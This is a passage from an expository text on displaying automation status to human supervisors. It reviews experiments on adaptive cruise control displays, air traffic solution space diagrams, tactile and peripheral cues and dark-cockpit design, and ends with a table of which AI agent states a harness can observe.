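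Bennett and Flach (1992), in *Graphical Displays*, asked whether one format can serve both people who need the relations among variables and people who need individual values. They reviewed research on attention and laboratory comparisons of displays, and concluded that neither ruled this out. The designer still has to make the individual values readable, for example by keeping scales or numbers beside the shape. Bennett and Flach also stressed that people's tasks concern the domain, while a graphic consists of visual features. A feature such as symmetry therefore helps an operator only if it represents something the operator needs to know.

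### A shape for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it behind slower traffic to keep a chosen gap. It can fail in ways drivers do not expect. In an experiment by Nilsson (1995), drivers approaching a stationary queue did not intervene because they believed the system could handle it. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) presents an ecological display designed to show drivers how close the system is to its limits.

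They modelled their system on one in a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. It could use only a third of the car's braking power, which limited its deceleration to 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second every second. If the car ahead braked harder than that, the gap shrank. The system also relied on radar, which heavy rain could block. When the radar lost the car ahead, the system treated the road as clear and accelerated to its set speed.

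An analysis of the driving task gave Seppelt and Lee three variables, all calculated from the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of the two cars:

time headway = distance / own speed

1 / time to collision = (own speed − speed of car ahead) / distance

closing speed = own speed − speed of car ahead

Time headway is how long the driver's car would take to reach the point where the car ahead is now. It sets the vertical position of a yellow shape, which sinks towards the bottom of the screen as the headway shrinks and leaves the top of the screen when the headway exceeds 7 seconds. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed, and its inverse sets the shape's height. The inverse is convenient because it grows with the danger and falls to zero when the speeds match. When time to collision exceeds 20 seconds, the shape stays at a minimum height. Closing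 speed sets the width. As a car gets dangerously close, the shape swells and sinks, much as a real object looms as it approaches.

While the gap is closing or steady, the shape is a triangle with its point at the bottom, like a yield sign. When the car ahead starts to pull away, the point widens into an edge and the triangle becomes a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee intended to look harmless. A driver can tell the two shapes apart without judging size.

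Suppose a driver doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 30 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. The headway is 30 / 25 = 1.2 seconds. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. The display shows a triangle below a dashed line near the bottom of the screen. The line marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds. The triangle is taller than its minimum height because the time to collision is well under 20 seconds. The table compares this case with four others in which the driver's speed is also 25 m/s.

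| Situation | Headway | Time to collision | Closing speed | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m behind a car doing 20 m/s | 1.2 s | 6 s | 5 m/s | Triangle below the headway line |
| Two seconds later, if neither car changes speed | 0.8 s | 4 s | 5 m/s | Lower and taller, same width |
| 75 m behind a car doing 20 m/s | 3.0 s | 15 s | 5 m/s | Triangle well above the line, short, same width |
| 30 m behind a car doing 25 m/s | 1.2 s | None | 0 | Smallest triangle, below the line |
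| 30 m behind a car doing 28 m/s | 1.2 s | None | −3 m/s | Trapezoid below the line |

In the last two cases the driver is too close but in no immediate danger, and the display shows both facts. It does not show the distance or the speed of either car. A headway of 1.2 seconds could mean 30 metres at 25 m/s or 15 metres at 12.5 m/s. The driver has a speedometer and can see the road, so leaving out distance and speed is probably a good trade.

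Two more dashed lines, at an angle, mark the limit of the system's braking. If the shape crosses them in either direction, by growing too tall or too wide, the system has reached 0.28 g. In the 30-metre case there is plenty in reserve. To match a steady car ahead before touching it, the driver's car must slow by at least

closing speed² / (2 × distance) = 25 / 60 ≈ 0.42 m/s²

or about 0.04 g. The same figure is half the closing speed multiplied by the inverse time to collision, and half of width times height is the area of a triangle. If both scales are linear, the area of the triangle therefore grows in proportion to the braking required, which makes the area a meaningful emergent feature.

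The calculation also shows a weakness in the fixed lines. A car ahead moving at a steady speed would require the full 0.28 g only when 0.9 seconds remained at a closing speed of 5 m/s, but with 2.7 seconds remaining at 15 m/s. The limit depends on height and width together, so lines that test each separately can only approximate it.

Seppelt and Lee used colour and movement to show the radar's state. As rain got heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to light grey. It froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead and jumped to the correct position when contact returned. The freeze is a poor signal because the shape also stays still when the driver is following another car at a steady distance.

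### The driving experiment

Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a simulator with 24 drivers aged 25 to 40. Each driver did four 20-minute drives, two in rain and two in heavy traffic. In each condition, drivers controlled their own speed in one drive and could switch the cruise control on and off in the other. Only some of the drivers had the display, and they had it for all four drives. It was on a seven-inch dashboard screen, about 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees below it.

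In traffic, the car ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to handle. In rain, the radar failed for half a second to just over five seconds at a time. Each drive with cruise control contained up to 44 failures, depending on how long the driver left the system on. The failures grew worse towards the middle of each spell of rain or traffic and then eased. If the driver did not intervene, the mildest failures barely changed the headway and the worst cut it from 1.5 to about 0.9 seconds.

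Drivers also did a secondary task, in which they listened to messages about the price, quality and waiting time of three restaurants and then answered questions aloud. Seppelt and Lee chose a spoken task so that it would not compete with the display for visual attention. They told drivers about the 0.28 g limit and pointed out the shapes and lines, but did not explain the variables or what the lines meant.

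In traffic, drivers with the display reacted faster to failures than drivers without it. Their reaction times were similar whatever the severity of the failure, while drivers without the display took longer to brake as failures became more severe. Drivers with the display also braked in response to more of the failures and at a more consistent headway, typically about 1.5 seconds. They had no collisions, while the drivers without the display had five.

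Seppelt and Lee report a probability of 0.025 that the collisions would split this unevenly by chance, but their test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation on five collisions gives about 0.06. That figure also assumes the collisions were independent, which they would not be if one driver had several. The brake reactions are better evidence because there were many more of them.

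Seppelt and Lee also classified the 163 times drivers took over from the cruise control as safe, if there was still a good margin, or unsafe. The group with the display and the group without it each made 49 unsafe interventions. The group with the display made 38 safe ones and the other group made 27, a difference that was not significant. In one cluster of early interventions in traffic, however, 9 of the 11 came from drivers with the display. The display seems to have encouraged some drivers to take over before they had to, but it did not stop late interventions.

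In rain, the display had no significant effect on how fast drivers braked after a radar failure or on their headway when they did. Drivers tended to switch the cruise control off in the rain, so they experienced few failures and braked only 46 times, which left little chance of detecting an effect. Seppelt and Lee also blamed the design, because the fading colour that signalled unreliable information made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen, which signalled missing information.

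In rain, drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 for those without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but fell just short of statistical significance. Drivers with the display also kept a more consistent headway under manual control. The continuous information evidently did not overload them, at least when the other task did not require them to look at anything.

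The experiment's main limitation is that the comparison group had no display, so it cannot show whether the shape mattered or whether any indication of headway would have done as well. A plain number, or a light that came on below 1.5 seconds, might have prevented the same collisions. Seppelt and Lee left out the icons found in production cars because most showed only settings, such as the chosen speed and gap, which would not have changed during the drives. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the value of the shape untested. The experiment also did not include a warning, so it could not show whether informing drivers works better than warning them.

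The instructions may also have favoured the display. Drivers were told to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and earned up to five dollars for doing so precisely. Seppelt and Lee argued that this was unlikely because both groups had the same instructions, but only the group with the display had a line on a screen marking the target.

Finally, the cruise control in the study failed 44 times in 20 minutes, far more often than real cruise control does. Seppelt and Lee thought that rarer failures might make the display more valuable, since people neglect automation that nearly always works. But people could also neglect the display, as they did the control wheel in Norman's cases.

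### Continuous feedback by eye and ear

Seppelt pursued the idea in a dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009). She used a quantitative model to predict how a driver's understanding of cruise control affects failures, proposed a way to decide what feedback drivers need, and assessed the benefits and drawbacks of giving it through vision and sound. She wanted drivers' trust in the automation to match its performance in the current situation. To judge how much to trust it, drivers need to know its purpose and how it works as well as how it is performing.

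Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, filled the main gap in the first experiment by comparing continuous information about the cruise control's state and limits with discrete warnings instead of an empty dashboard. In their simulator study of 48 drivers, those with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure forced them to. This supports continuous feedback much more strongly than the earlier comparison did. It still does not isolate the effect of the display's shape, because the continuous feedback also included information about margins that the warnings did not.

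In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two, which performed best. A driver looking at the road can hear a sound but may miss a change on a dashboard screen, although a continuous sound may also be tiresome. Seppelt and Lee concluded that how much a driver must look at and think about continuous feedback depends largely on whether the display is visual, auditory or both, and on how complex it is.

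### The solution space diagram

The cruise control shape shows one relation between two cars. An air traffic controller has to consider many aircraft at once, and needs to know whether two of them are in conflict and how to resolve the conflict. The solution space diagram shows every combination of heading and speed available to one aircraft, and marks those that would bring it too close to another.

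Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1000 feet apart vertically. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*, explain how software constructs the diagram for aircraft at the same altitude. For an aircraft A that the controller has selected and another aircraft B, the steps are:

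1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B.
2. Draw the two lines from A that just touch the circle. They form a cone. If A's velocity relative to B points into the cone, A will eventually enter the circle unless one of them changes course or speed.
3. Shift the cone by B's velocity. The cone now applies to A's own velocity, so the controller does not have to subtract one velocity from the other.
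4. Draw two circles around A for its minimum and maximum speeds, and keep only the part of the cone between them.

A line from aircraft A points in its current direction of flight, and the line's length shows its speed. If the tip of the line is inside the coloured zone, the aircraft are in conflict. The controller can drag the tip to a clear area to choose a new heading, a new speed or both.

The angle between the centre of the cone and either side depends only on the distance d between the aircraft:

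sin(angle) = 5 / d

The angle between the zone's centre line and each edge is 30 degrees when the other aircraft is 10 nautical miles away and about 7 degrees at 40, so a wide zone means a nearby aircraft. Suppose A is flying at 240 knots, directly behind B, which is 10 nautical miles ahead and flying the same way at 200 knots. A gains 40 nautical miles an hour on B, so the distance between them will fall below 5 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes, and the tip of A's line lies inside the zone. The controller could slow A to just under 200 knots or turn it by about 6 degrees to either side. On an ordinary radar screen the controller would have to work out both options, but the diagram shows them as clear space.

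When several aircraft are around A, their zones overlap, and the emergent feature is the clear space that remains. The diagram leaves the choice of a solution within that space to the controller, who can prefer a small change of course, a direct route to the destination or a wide safety margin.

The overlap also makes the separate aircraft harder to identify, and Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues describe how this can make position errors harder to spot. The diagram may use positions broadcast by the aircraft, which studies have found to be off by as much as 7.5 nautical miles, while the screen behind it shows radar positions. A wrong position shifts the zone and can open a false gap between two zones, where a course that looks safe leads to a conflict. To spot the error, the controller has to match each zone to its aircraft.

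They therefore let users click on a zone to highlight the aircraft that produced it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. In their experiment, 16 students and staff who already knew the diagram supervised automation whose advice was sometimes based on a false aircraft position. In complex traffic, the eight people with highlighting diagnosed significantly more position errors than the other eight. They did not reject significantly more of the bad advice, partly because many participants accepted advice just to gain manual control of the aircraft. Highlighting helped people recover the individual values behind the shape, but they had to click or point to use it, so it would be of little use to someone whose attention was elsewhere.

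### What novices saw in the diagram

Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, used eye-tracking to find what people look at less when such a diagram is available. They showed 24 engineering students still images of two aircraft on converging paths. The students had ten seconds to press the space bar if they thought the aircraft would collide. One group saw the solution space diagram around one of the aircraft and the other did not. The main results cover 36 images.

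| Measure | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Average time to detect a conflict | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Viewing time on the aircraft that could carry the diagram | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Viewing time on the other aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |

Students with the diagram detected more conflicts, detected them sooner and found the task much easier. The difference in false alarms was not significant, even though the diagram always showed the correct answer. Students with the diagram also looked about half as much at the other aircraft and at the paths leading to the point where the two aircraft might meet. This did no harm in the experiment. Eisma and colleagues warned that people who look less at the aircraft could miss a collision if the diagram were wrong, but they did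 not test that.

Many of the false alarms came from six of the eighteen images without a conflict. In these six, the velocity line crossed the red zone but its tip came out on the other side, in clear space. They had the highest false-alarm rates, 27% or 36%, while some other safe images produced none. Some students had apparently taken any overlap between the line and the red zone as a conflict, although only the tip counts. The overlap was conspicuous, but it represented nothing in the work domain, and the designers had not intended it as a signal.

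Eisma and colleagues recommended caution with such displays, and suggested more explicit advice or full automation where it is reliable enough. Their experiment supports the caution better than the alternatives. The students had only a few sentences of instruction, and their yes-or-no task did not use the diagram's main advantage of showing several ways out of a conflict. Better training might correct the misreading, as might a small change to the drawing, such as a bold dot at the tip and a much fainter line behind it.

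## Deciding where the signal appears and how strongly it asks for attention

A shape that people can read at a glance helps only when they look at it. Seppelt and Lee's first cruise control display was on the dashboard, so drivers had to look away from the road to read it. Someone writing a report may not look at the automation's display for minutes at a time. The designer therefore has to choose which sense the signal should reach, and how strongly it should pull people away from what they are doing.

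### What sight, sound and touch can carry

People read with the centre of their gaze, the small area where the eye resolves fine detail. Outside it they cannot make out a label like RETARD, but they detect movement and sudden changes in brightness very well. Sarter points out that such changes attract attention involuntarily and that people take in peripheral information with little or no conscious effort. The useful field of view shrinks under stress or heavy mental load, an effect known as tunnel vision. Pilots and others with long practice at dividing their attention among displays seem to suffer less from it. Designers have built only a few peripheral displays for cockpits, mostly to help pilots steer. The Malcolm horizon, for example, showed the aircraft's attitude.

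Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and it can convey a trend. A pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, beeps with each heartbeat and lowers the pitch as the oxygen level falls, so an anaesthetist can hear the patient getting worse while looking at something else. But sounds compete with speech and with one another. *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues* (Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, 2009) cites a flight simulator study by Latorella in which air traffic control instructions interrupted pilots during a listening task. The pilots made far fewer errors on that task when the instructions appeared as text than when they were spoken.

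Touch also works wherever the eyes and head are pointing, and it disrupts other work less than sound does. The stick shaker uses touch to warn of an emergency. But touch conveys little detail. Gilliland and Schlegel tapped people lightly on the head to signal threats during flight. People noticed every tap, but they located 93% of taps correctly with six possible places and only 47% with twelve. Locating the taps also made them worse at their other tasks.

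Touch works well as a reminder of which mode a device is in. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* describes experiments with a text editor in which the same keys either typed text or moved around the document, depending on the mode. People changed mode with the keyboard or a foot pedal, and some also had a visual indication of the mode. Both the feel of the pedal and the visual indication reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. The pedal helps because people make the change with their own foot. When automation changes mode by itself, the user makes no such movement, so the designer has to supply the sensation artificially.

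### Mode changes seen and felt

Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tried to make uncommanded mode changes visible in peripheral vision. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner while watching for these changes and other events, such as nearby traffic. Their flying tasks ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation, which was the hardest. Nikolic and Sarter compared the ordinary mode label with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors.

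Pilots detected significantly more mode changes with the two new displays, and they tracked their flight path and noticed traffic as well as before. The colour of the cue showed which of two kinds of change had happened, and Sarter reports that pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes. That figure makes the displays look more effective than they were, because pilots still missed a considerable number of changes and could not have misidentified those.

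Sklar and Sarter (1999) used a similar simulator but put a small vibrating device on the pilot's wrist. A vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of mode change, and one on the outer wrist meant another. A third of the pilots had only visual cues, a third only vibrations, and a third both. According to Ohio State News' *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots*, those with visual cues alone noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case after about two seconds instead of five. The vibrations helped most when the pilots were busiest. Pilots misread 7 of 168 vibrations, and the vibrations did not affect their other tasks.

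Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm for something else, such as moving the controls, as Ohio State News also mentions. The experiments also made mode changes easier to detect with every display than they are in ordinary flying, because these pilots knew they had to report them. In the eye-tracking study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, pilots did not look at the display during most unexpected mode changes.

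### Cues that describe the interruption

After noticing a cue, a person has to decide whether the event is worth attending to. If they have to stop and look to find out, the cue has already interrupted their work. Sarter adopts Woods's idea that people should be able to judge a signal without turning towards it, which means the signal itself has to convey something about what has happened.

Hameed and colleagues tested how much a cue can convey. Thirty engineering students checked simple sums on a screen, where each number appeared for only a second or two. In half of the ten-second trials, a cue announced that a simulated water system on a space shuttle needed attention. The cue was a flashing green circle about 6 degrees from the sum, or a vibration on one finger. It carried three items of information:

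- *Which of three subsystems needed attention*, shown by which circle flashed or which finger felt the vibration.
- *How important the job was*, shown by a rate of about 1, 5 or 15 pulses a second.
- *How long the job would take*, shown by a cue lasting about 3 or 6 seconds.

For comparison, the students also worked with an ordinary notification, an exclamation mark over a small clock icon that carried no further information.

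| Measure | Exclamation mark | Flashing circle | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues detected | 83.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Sums judged correctly when a cue appeared | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Sums judged correctly when no cue appeared | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.9% |

The students read all three items correctly 70.7% of the time. They got the subsystem right in 95.1% of cases, the importance in 88.2% and the duration in 83.1%. Multiplying these rates gives 69.7%, almost the same as the observed figure, so a mistake about one item hardly affected the chance of a mistake about another. Each item added to a cue therefore adds its own errors. The students decided whether to switch based on importance, as instructed, and the expected duration made no difference. If the cues had left out duration, the students would probably have read about 84% of them completely correctly (0.951 × 0.882) and made the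 same decisions.

When students correctly read a job's importance, they switched to 93.1% of the urgent jobs and only 1.3% of the unimportant ones.

However, accuracy on the sums fell by 3.6 percentage points when a circle flashed. The drop with the exclamation mark was smaller and not significant, and vibrations made little difference. Hameed and colleagues thought the flash drew the students' eyes away from the sum. The cockpit experiments found no such interference, perhaps because a pilot can glance away from a flight path and correct it afterwards, whereas a student who misses a number cannot go back to it.

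The near-perfect detection rates would be hard to repeat elsewhere. The circles were larger and brighter than the clock icon, so position was not their only advantage. The students kept their heads still and their hands flat on a table. Cues also came every twenty seconds on average, while someone supervising reliable automation might feel one vibration a month. Sarter notes that people detect cues better in a sensory channel where they expect them.

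### Changes that people miss

People can miss a large change, even one they have been told to expect, if something else flickers or moves at the same moment. Psychologists call this change blindness. A blank screen shown for a fraction of a second between two versions of a picture is enough to cause it.

In *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*, Lu and Sarter report that change blindness also occurs with touch. Twenty students monitored nine simulated drone video feeds and wore vibrating devices on their backs, arranged to match the feeds. In each trial, one feed lit up or the students felt pulses on one part of their backs, and they had to report whether the light grew brighter or the pulses grew stronger. Sometimes a burst of simulated static coincided with the change.

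Students detected 85% of the changes in vibration when there was no interfering vibration, or 96% when they also had a second task. They detected 48% when all the devices buzzed at once and 52% when only some did. Anyone who puts a vibrating cue in a vehicle or aircraft has to allow for other vibrations.

The students noticed that a feed had become brighter even when there was static on the screen. The feed's whole background changed at once, to about eighteen times its earlier brightness, whereas most experiments on change blindness alter one detail of a scene. Lu and Sarter therefore suggest that designers use changes to a whole area, though they want more systematic tests. Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found that people detected significantly fewer peripheral cues against a moving background with similar colours, which is typical of modern cockpit displays.

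A cue that appears only at the moment of change needs to be paired with a lasting indication, so that someone who misses the cue can look up a minute later and still find out what happened.

### Levels of attention

Designers classify peripheral displays by how strongly they draw attention. *Informative Keyboard and its Application to Raise Awareness of Smartphone Use* (Domaszewicz, Sienicki and Obirek, 2025) uses a five-level scale from earlier research. The table applies the scale to the leaking DURESS reservoir, whose automatic controller can raise the inflow to at most 12 units a second.

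| Level | How the display behaves | Example in DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | It shows the state only to someone who looks for it | The flow figures are on a screen that the operator can open |
| Change blind | It changes without drawing the eye | A bar showing the spare inflow slowly gets shorter |
| Make aware | It changes noticeably but mildly | The bar pulses once when the inflow reaches 11 |
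| Interrupt | It draws the operator away from other work | A tone sounds when the inflow reaches 12 and the water level starts to fall |
| Demand action | It continues until the operator responds | An alarm sounds until the operator deals with the nearly empty reservoir |

At the "change blind" level, designers deliberately make the display change in ways people tend not to notice. The Ambient Orb, a glowing ball whose colour represents a value, works this way. Its owner can check it at any time, and a change of colour does not interrupt a conversation. Because people can miss the change, nobody should rely on such a display to signal that something has gone wrong.

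One system can use several levels, as in the table, moving up as the time left to act gets shorter. The alarms that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988 are instead graded by likelihood, showing whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Sarter reports that under high workload these alarms are better than ordinary on-or-off alarms at helping operators decide when to break off a task.

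Moving up a level too early disrupts the operator's other work. McFarlane compared ways of interrupting people and found that immediate interruptions got prompt attention but caused more errors in the continuous task they interrupted. When people could choose when to respond, they did that task more accurately but might respond to the interruption too late. An operator whose reservoir will last another hour should be able to choose when to respond.

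### Putting the signal where people already look

A designer can put the signal where people already look. Pilots ordinarily have to work out from the mode label which of the aircraft's speed, height and course the automation is controlling. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) recommends drawing a green border around the relevant values when the mode changes, so that a pilot who checks the speed also sees whether the automation is holding it. On TK1951, the speed would have had no border because the automation was not holding it.

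Domaszewicz and colleagues apply the same idea to the enlarged letter that many phone keyboards show above each key as the user presses it. They colour the letter's background to show how much the person has used the phone recently. The software updates its estimate about every half hour, so the user usually sees the same colour with every keystroke of a message.

They expect people to notice these repeated flashes of colour more readily than a coloured icon on the home screen, but they have not tested this. People also see the signal only while they are typing, so the method suits information that can wait, such as the progress of a long job, and would be a poor way to report a fault.

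### Codes have to be learned

Colours, pulses and movements can convey information without words, but only to people who know what they mean. In *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, Kunchay and Abdullah (2021) surveyed 1,006 smart speaker users in seven countries about the light patterns the devices use to show what they are doing. On average, users correctly identified 37% of the patterns, so everyday use had evidently not taught them what most of the patterns mean. They may understand more at home, where someone who has just spoken to a speaker can guess that its light means it is listening. But a person who glances at automation after twenty minutes of other work has no such clue.

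A single light can also show only a limited number of patterns that people can tell apart. *The Signal Rail* (Grella, 2026), a proposal for a status display for AI agents, describes an experiment by Harrison and colleagues (2012) with 24 ways of making one small light blink or fade. They wanted to convey eleven states of a device, but people could distinguish only five groups of states. None of the patterns was good at conveying that the device was unable to do something, which is the state a supervisor most needs to recognise. People can also misread direction. In a survey about a self-driving car with a moving strip of light, they took the movement to mean the reverse of what the designers had intended.

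Training considerably improves how accurately people read a code. Hameed's students had practised their code shortly before using it, and they read each item correctly more than 80% of the time. Designers who cannot count on training can keep a text label beside the signal, as Grella does, so that people learn the code whenever they read the label. They can also keep the code small and never give a cue two meanings, in line with Vicente and Rasmussen's principle of one cue for each constraint. A code should not depend on hue alone, because some users are colour-blind. Colours that also differ in lightness are safer.

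### The quiet, dark flight deck

Many designers would question whether a display should show anything when all systems are operating normally. Grella traces this view to guidelines that Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1981. The guidelines called for a quiet, dark flight deck during normal operation, with no alerts unless safety or operation requires them. Airbus applies the same rule to the panel above the pilots' heads, so an unlit panel means everything is in its normal state.

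There are two good arguments for the rule. People's attention is limited, and a display that is always on uses some of it even when there is nothing to report. Constant activity also makes important signals harder to notice. Movement cannot signal a change if the indicator is always moving, and one more lit lamp is hard to spot on a panel where many are already lit.

Seppelt and Lee argue, by contrast, that informing people continuously can be better than warning them, as their experiment with 48 drivers suggested. A dark panel also shares a weakness with any alarm panel, because it stays dark during faults that nobody foresaw.

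The two positions conflict less than they appear to. An airliner's cockpit is never completely dark in normal flight, because it always shows the pilots their speed, height and attitude. The dark-cockpit rule covers alerts and the state of equipment such as pumps and generators, which are mostly either normal or not. Seppelt and Lee were concerned with a margin that changes from second to second. The remaining dispute is whether the state of the automation should be shown only when it is abnormal, as with a pump, or continuously, as with airspeed.

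### Does a constant display distract?

Heitor, Moreira and Gonçalves (2026), in *Incidental Visualizations*, directly tested whether a display distracts people. They expected one that appeared only at relevant moments to disturb people less than one that was always on. Thirty young adults with engineering backgrounds played Sudoku and Connect Four while wearing a headset that could add a small chart beside the board. The chart summarised the state of the game, such as which quarter of the Sudoku grid was most complete. Every player tried four versions, in which the chart was always visible, appeared at relevant points in the game, appeared at regular intervals, or never appeared. From time to time, a voice asked a question that could be answered from the chart.

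The players found any chart more disruptive than no chart, but in both games they rated the constant chart the least disruptive of the three. They also reported the least workload with it. In Sudoku, the median workload score was 3.8 with the constant chart, 5.8 with the chart that appeared at relevant moments, 7.0 with the periodic chart and 8.0 with no chart. Their performance did not differ significantly among the four versions.

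This is evidence against the assumption that a constant display must distract more than an occasional one, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. A chart that appears and disappears attracts the eye because it creates sudden changes at the edge of vision, whereas a constant chart becomes part of the background.

The experiment also favoured the constant chart in other ways. Players had practised with it in the warm-up, and it was always visible when they were asked a question. Without any chart, they had to work out the answer themselves, which would explain the high workload. A supervisor who isn't being asked questions has less reason to look at a display, and Heitor and colleagues did not test whether players would notice an unexpected change in it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a constant display need not be a burden, but it does not show that people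 will keep watching it.

### Showing drivers what the automation can handle

Driving experiments come closer to the real problem, because the automation can fail and the driver has to take over. Researchers have continuously shown drivers how reliable the automation is (Helldin and colleagues, 2013) or how close it is to its limits. He, Kanaan and Donmez note in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* that such displays improved drivers' reactions when they had to take over. They asked whether the displays also help drivers anticipate trouble.

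The 48 drivers, half of them novices, used a simulator in which the car kept its own speed and lane. They could also do a word-search task on a touchscreen, which took their eyes off the road. The cruise control could brake at no more than 0.3 g. Sixteen drivers had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on.

Another sixteen had a capability display, which drew up to four green bars on the road ahead. Each additional bar meant the automation could handle harder braking by the car in front, from 0.4 g through 0.6 g and 0.8 g to a dead stop. If the automation could not handle the situation, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps signalled the driver to take over.

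The physics behind the bars is simple. If both cars are travelling at speed v, and the car in front brakes to a halt at a rate a, the automation needs a gap of at least

gap = (v² / 2) × (1 / 0.3g − 1 / a)

This calculation leaves out any delay before the automation brakes. At the highway speed of 96.6 km/h, the gap is about 31 metres for braking at 0.4 g, 61 metres for 0.6 g, 76 metres for 0.8 g and 122 metres for a dead stop. The cruise control normally followed two seconds behind, or about 54 metres. By this calculation, a driver following steadily on the highway would have seen one bar, and could have known long before any emergency that the automation could not handle hard braking ahead.

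The last sixteen drivers had the same bars and warnings, plus a small map in the corner of the windscreen. The map showed the vehicles that mattered and the paths they might take. For example, when a slow tractor was holding up a line of cars, the map showed the tractor before the car directly in front began to brake.

Each driver met eight developing conflicts like this one, four of which the automation could not handle. He and his colleagues counted how often drivers intervened or got ready to, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake, before the conflict became unmistakable. Compared with the basic display, the odds of this were 2.6 times as high with the map and lower by a factor of 3.8 with the capability display alone. Drivers who had only the bars and warnings did not intervene early in any of their 128 conflicts. They were slower to look at the clues on the road and, once those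 clues had appeared, spent more time on the word search than either of the other groups.

The capability display still made driving safer than the basic display did when the driver had to step in. In those conflicts, drivers with the map had the longest minimum gap to the car ahead, followed by those with the capability display and then those with the basic one. In conflicts that the automation could handle, drivers with the capability display got closer to the car ahead than the other two groups did. They also found the automation more satisfying than drivers with the map did.

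By contrast, Seppelt and Lee's drivers acted earlier when they had continuous information. The warnings may explain the difference. Seppelt and Lee compared continuous information with warnings, while He and colleagues gave drivers both at once. Their beeps sounded every time the driver had to take over, so waiting for them was a reasonable strategy. He and colleagues did not test the bars without the beeps, so we cannot tell which of the two made drivers passive.

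The map may also have succeeded because it described the traffic that the automation had to deal with, whereas the bars described the automation itself. Drivers could see a conflict developing on the map and act on it, but a bar showed only what would happen if somebody braked. This fits the result of Furukawa, Nakatani and Inagaki, whose display showed the automation's intentions together with the process it was controlling.

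### Which tasks favour which display

A continuous display is worth its space when the state changes gradually and acting early makes a difference. Headway, spare braking and spare inflow all meet both conditions. The display should sit where the person already looks, or use sound if the primary task occupies the eyes but not the ears.

The dark panel suits many parts that are either working or not, if sensors can detect failures reliably and the operator has nothing to do until one occurs. Forty green lamps for forty healthy pumps would not help the operator decide anything and would make a red one harder to find.

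Sudden events need a separate cue, because a driver who looks at a continuous display every ten seconds will usually learn too late that the radar has lost the car ahead. A mode change is also sudden but rarely an emergency in itself, so a brief vibration or a flash at the edge of vision is enough, with a lasting indication for anyone who misses it. A full alarm is for cases where the person must act within seconds. People will come to wait for a very reliable alarm, so the designer has to assume that they will do nothing before it sounds.

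The TK1951 crew needed more than one of these. They had a continuous display of airspeed and an alarm, but no effective cue when the autothrottle went into retard flare, more than a minute before the stick shaker went off. A vibration on the wrist then would probably have got the captain's attention. But if the same vibration had also marked the harmless retard mode, he could have dismissed it, because the crew wanted the engines at idle just then. The two modes would have needed different vibrations, for example on opposite sides of the wrist, as Sklar and Sarter used, and the captain would have had to know what the difference meant.

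## Showing what one AI agent is doing while its user works on something else

No instrument measures how well an AI agent is doing while it fixes a bug or fills in a spreadsheet. Displays for reservoirs and cars, by contrast, can rely on flow meters to measure the water and radar to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 users of AI tools and watched three people who work with agents that operate a computer. Twelve of them moved on to other work while a tool ran, and some kept switching windows to check its progress. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that software developers similarly oversee coding agents through a changing set of ad hoc habits. A display could spare people much of this checking, but only part of what they want to know can be shown as fact.

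### What the harness knows

The harness is the ordinary software around a language model. It runs the tools the model calls, records the results and enforces permissions, so it can track some of the agent's activity without interpreting anything the model writes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness triggers an event before and after each tool call, when a tool fails, when the agent needs permission, and when a turn ends, either normally or because of an error. Developers can attach a small program to any of these events, so a display can show them without a second model.

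| State | What the harness has observed | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The model is producing text, or a tool is at work | Whether the work is getting anywhere |
| Calling a tool | The tool's name, its input and its result | Whether this was the right thing to do |
| Waiting for input | A request for permission or an answer is open | Whether the agent should have asked about something else too |
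| Failed | A process or request ended with an error | Whether the work done so far is usable |
| Finished | The model has stopped and handed back control | Whether the task is done |

Even these facts can be ambiguous. A formal request for permission is clear, but an agent can also end an ordinary message with a question. Software then has to guess from the text whether the agent needs an answer or the question is only a courtesy.

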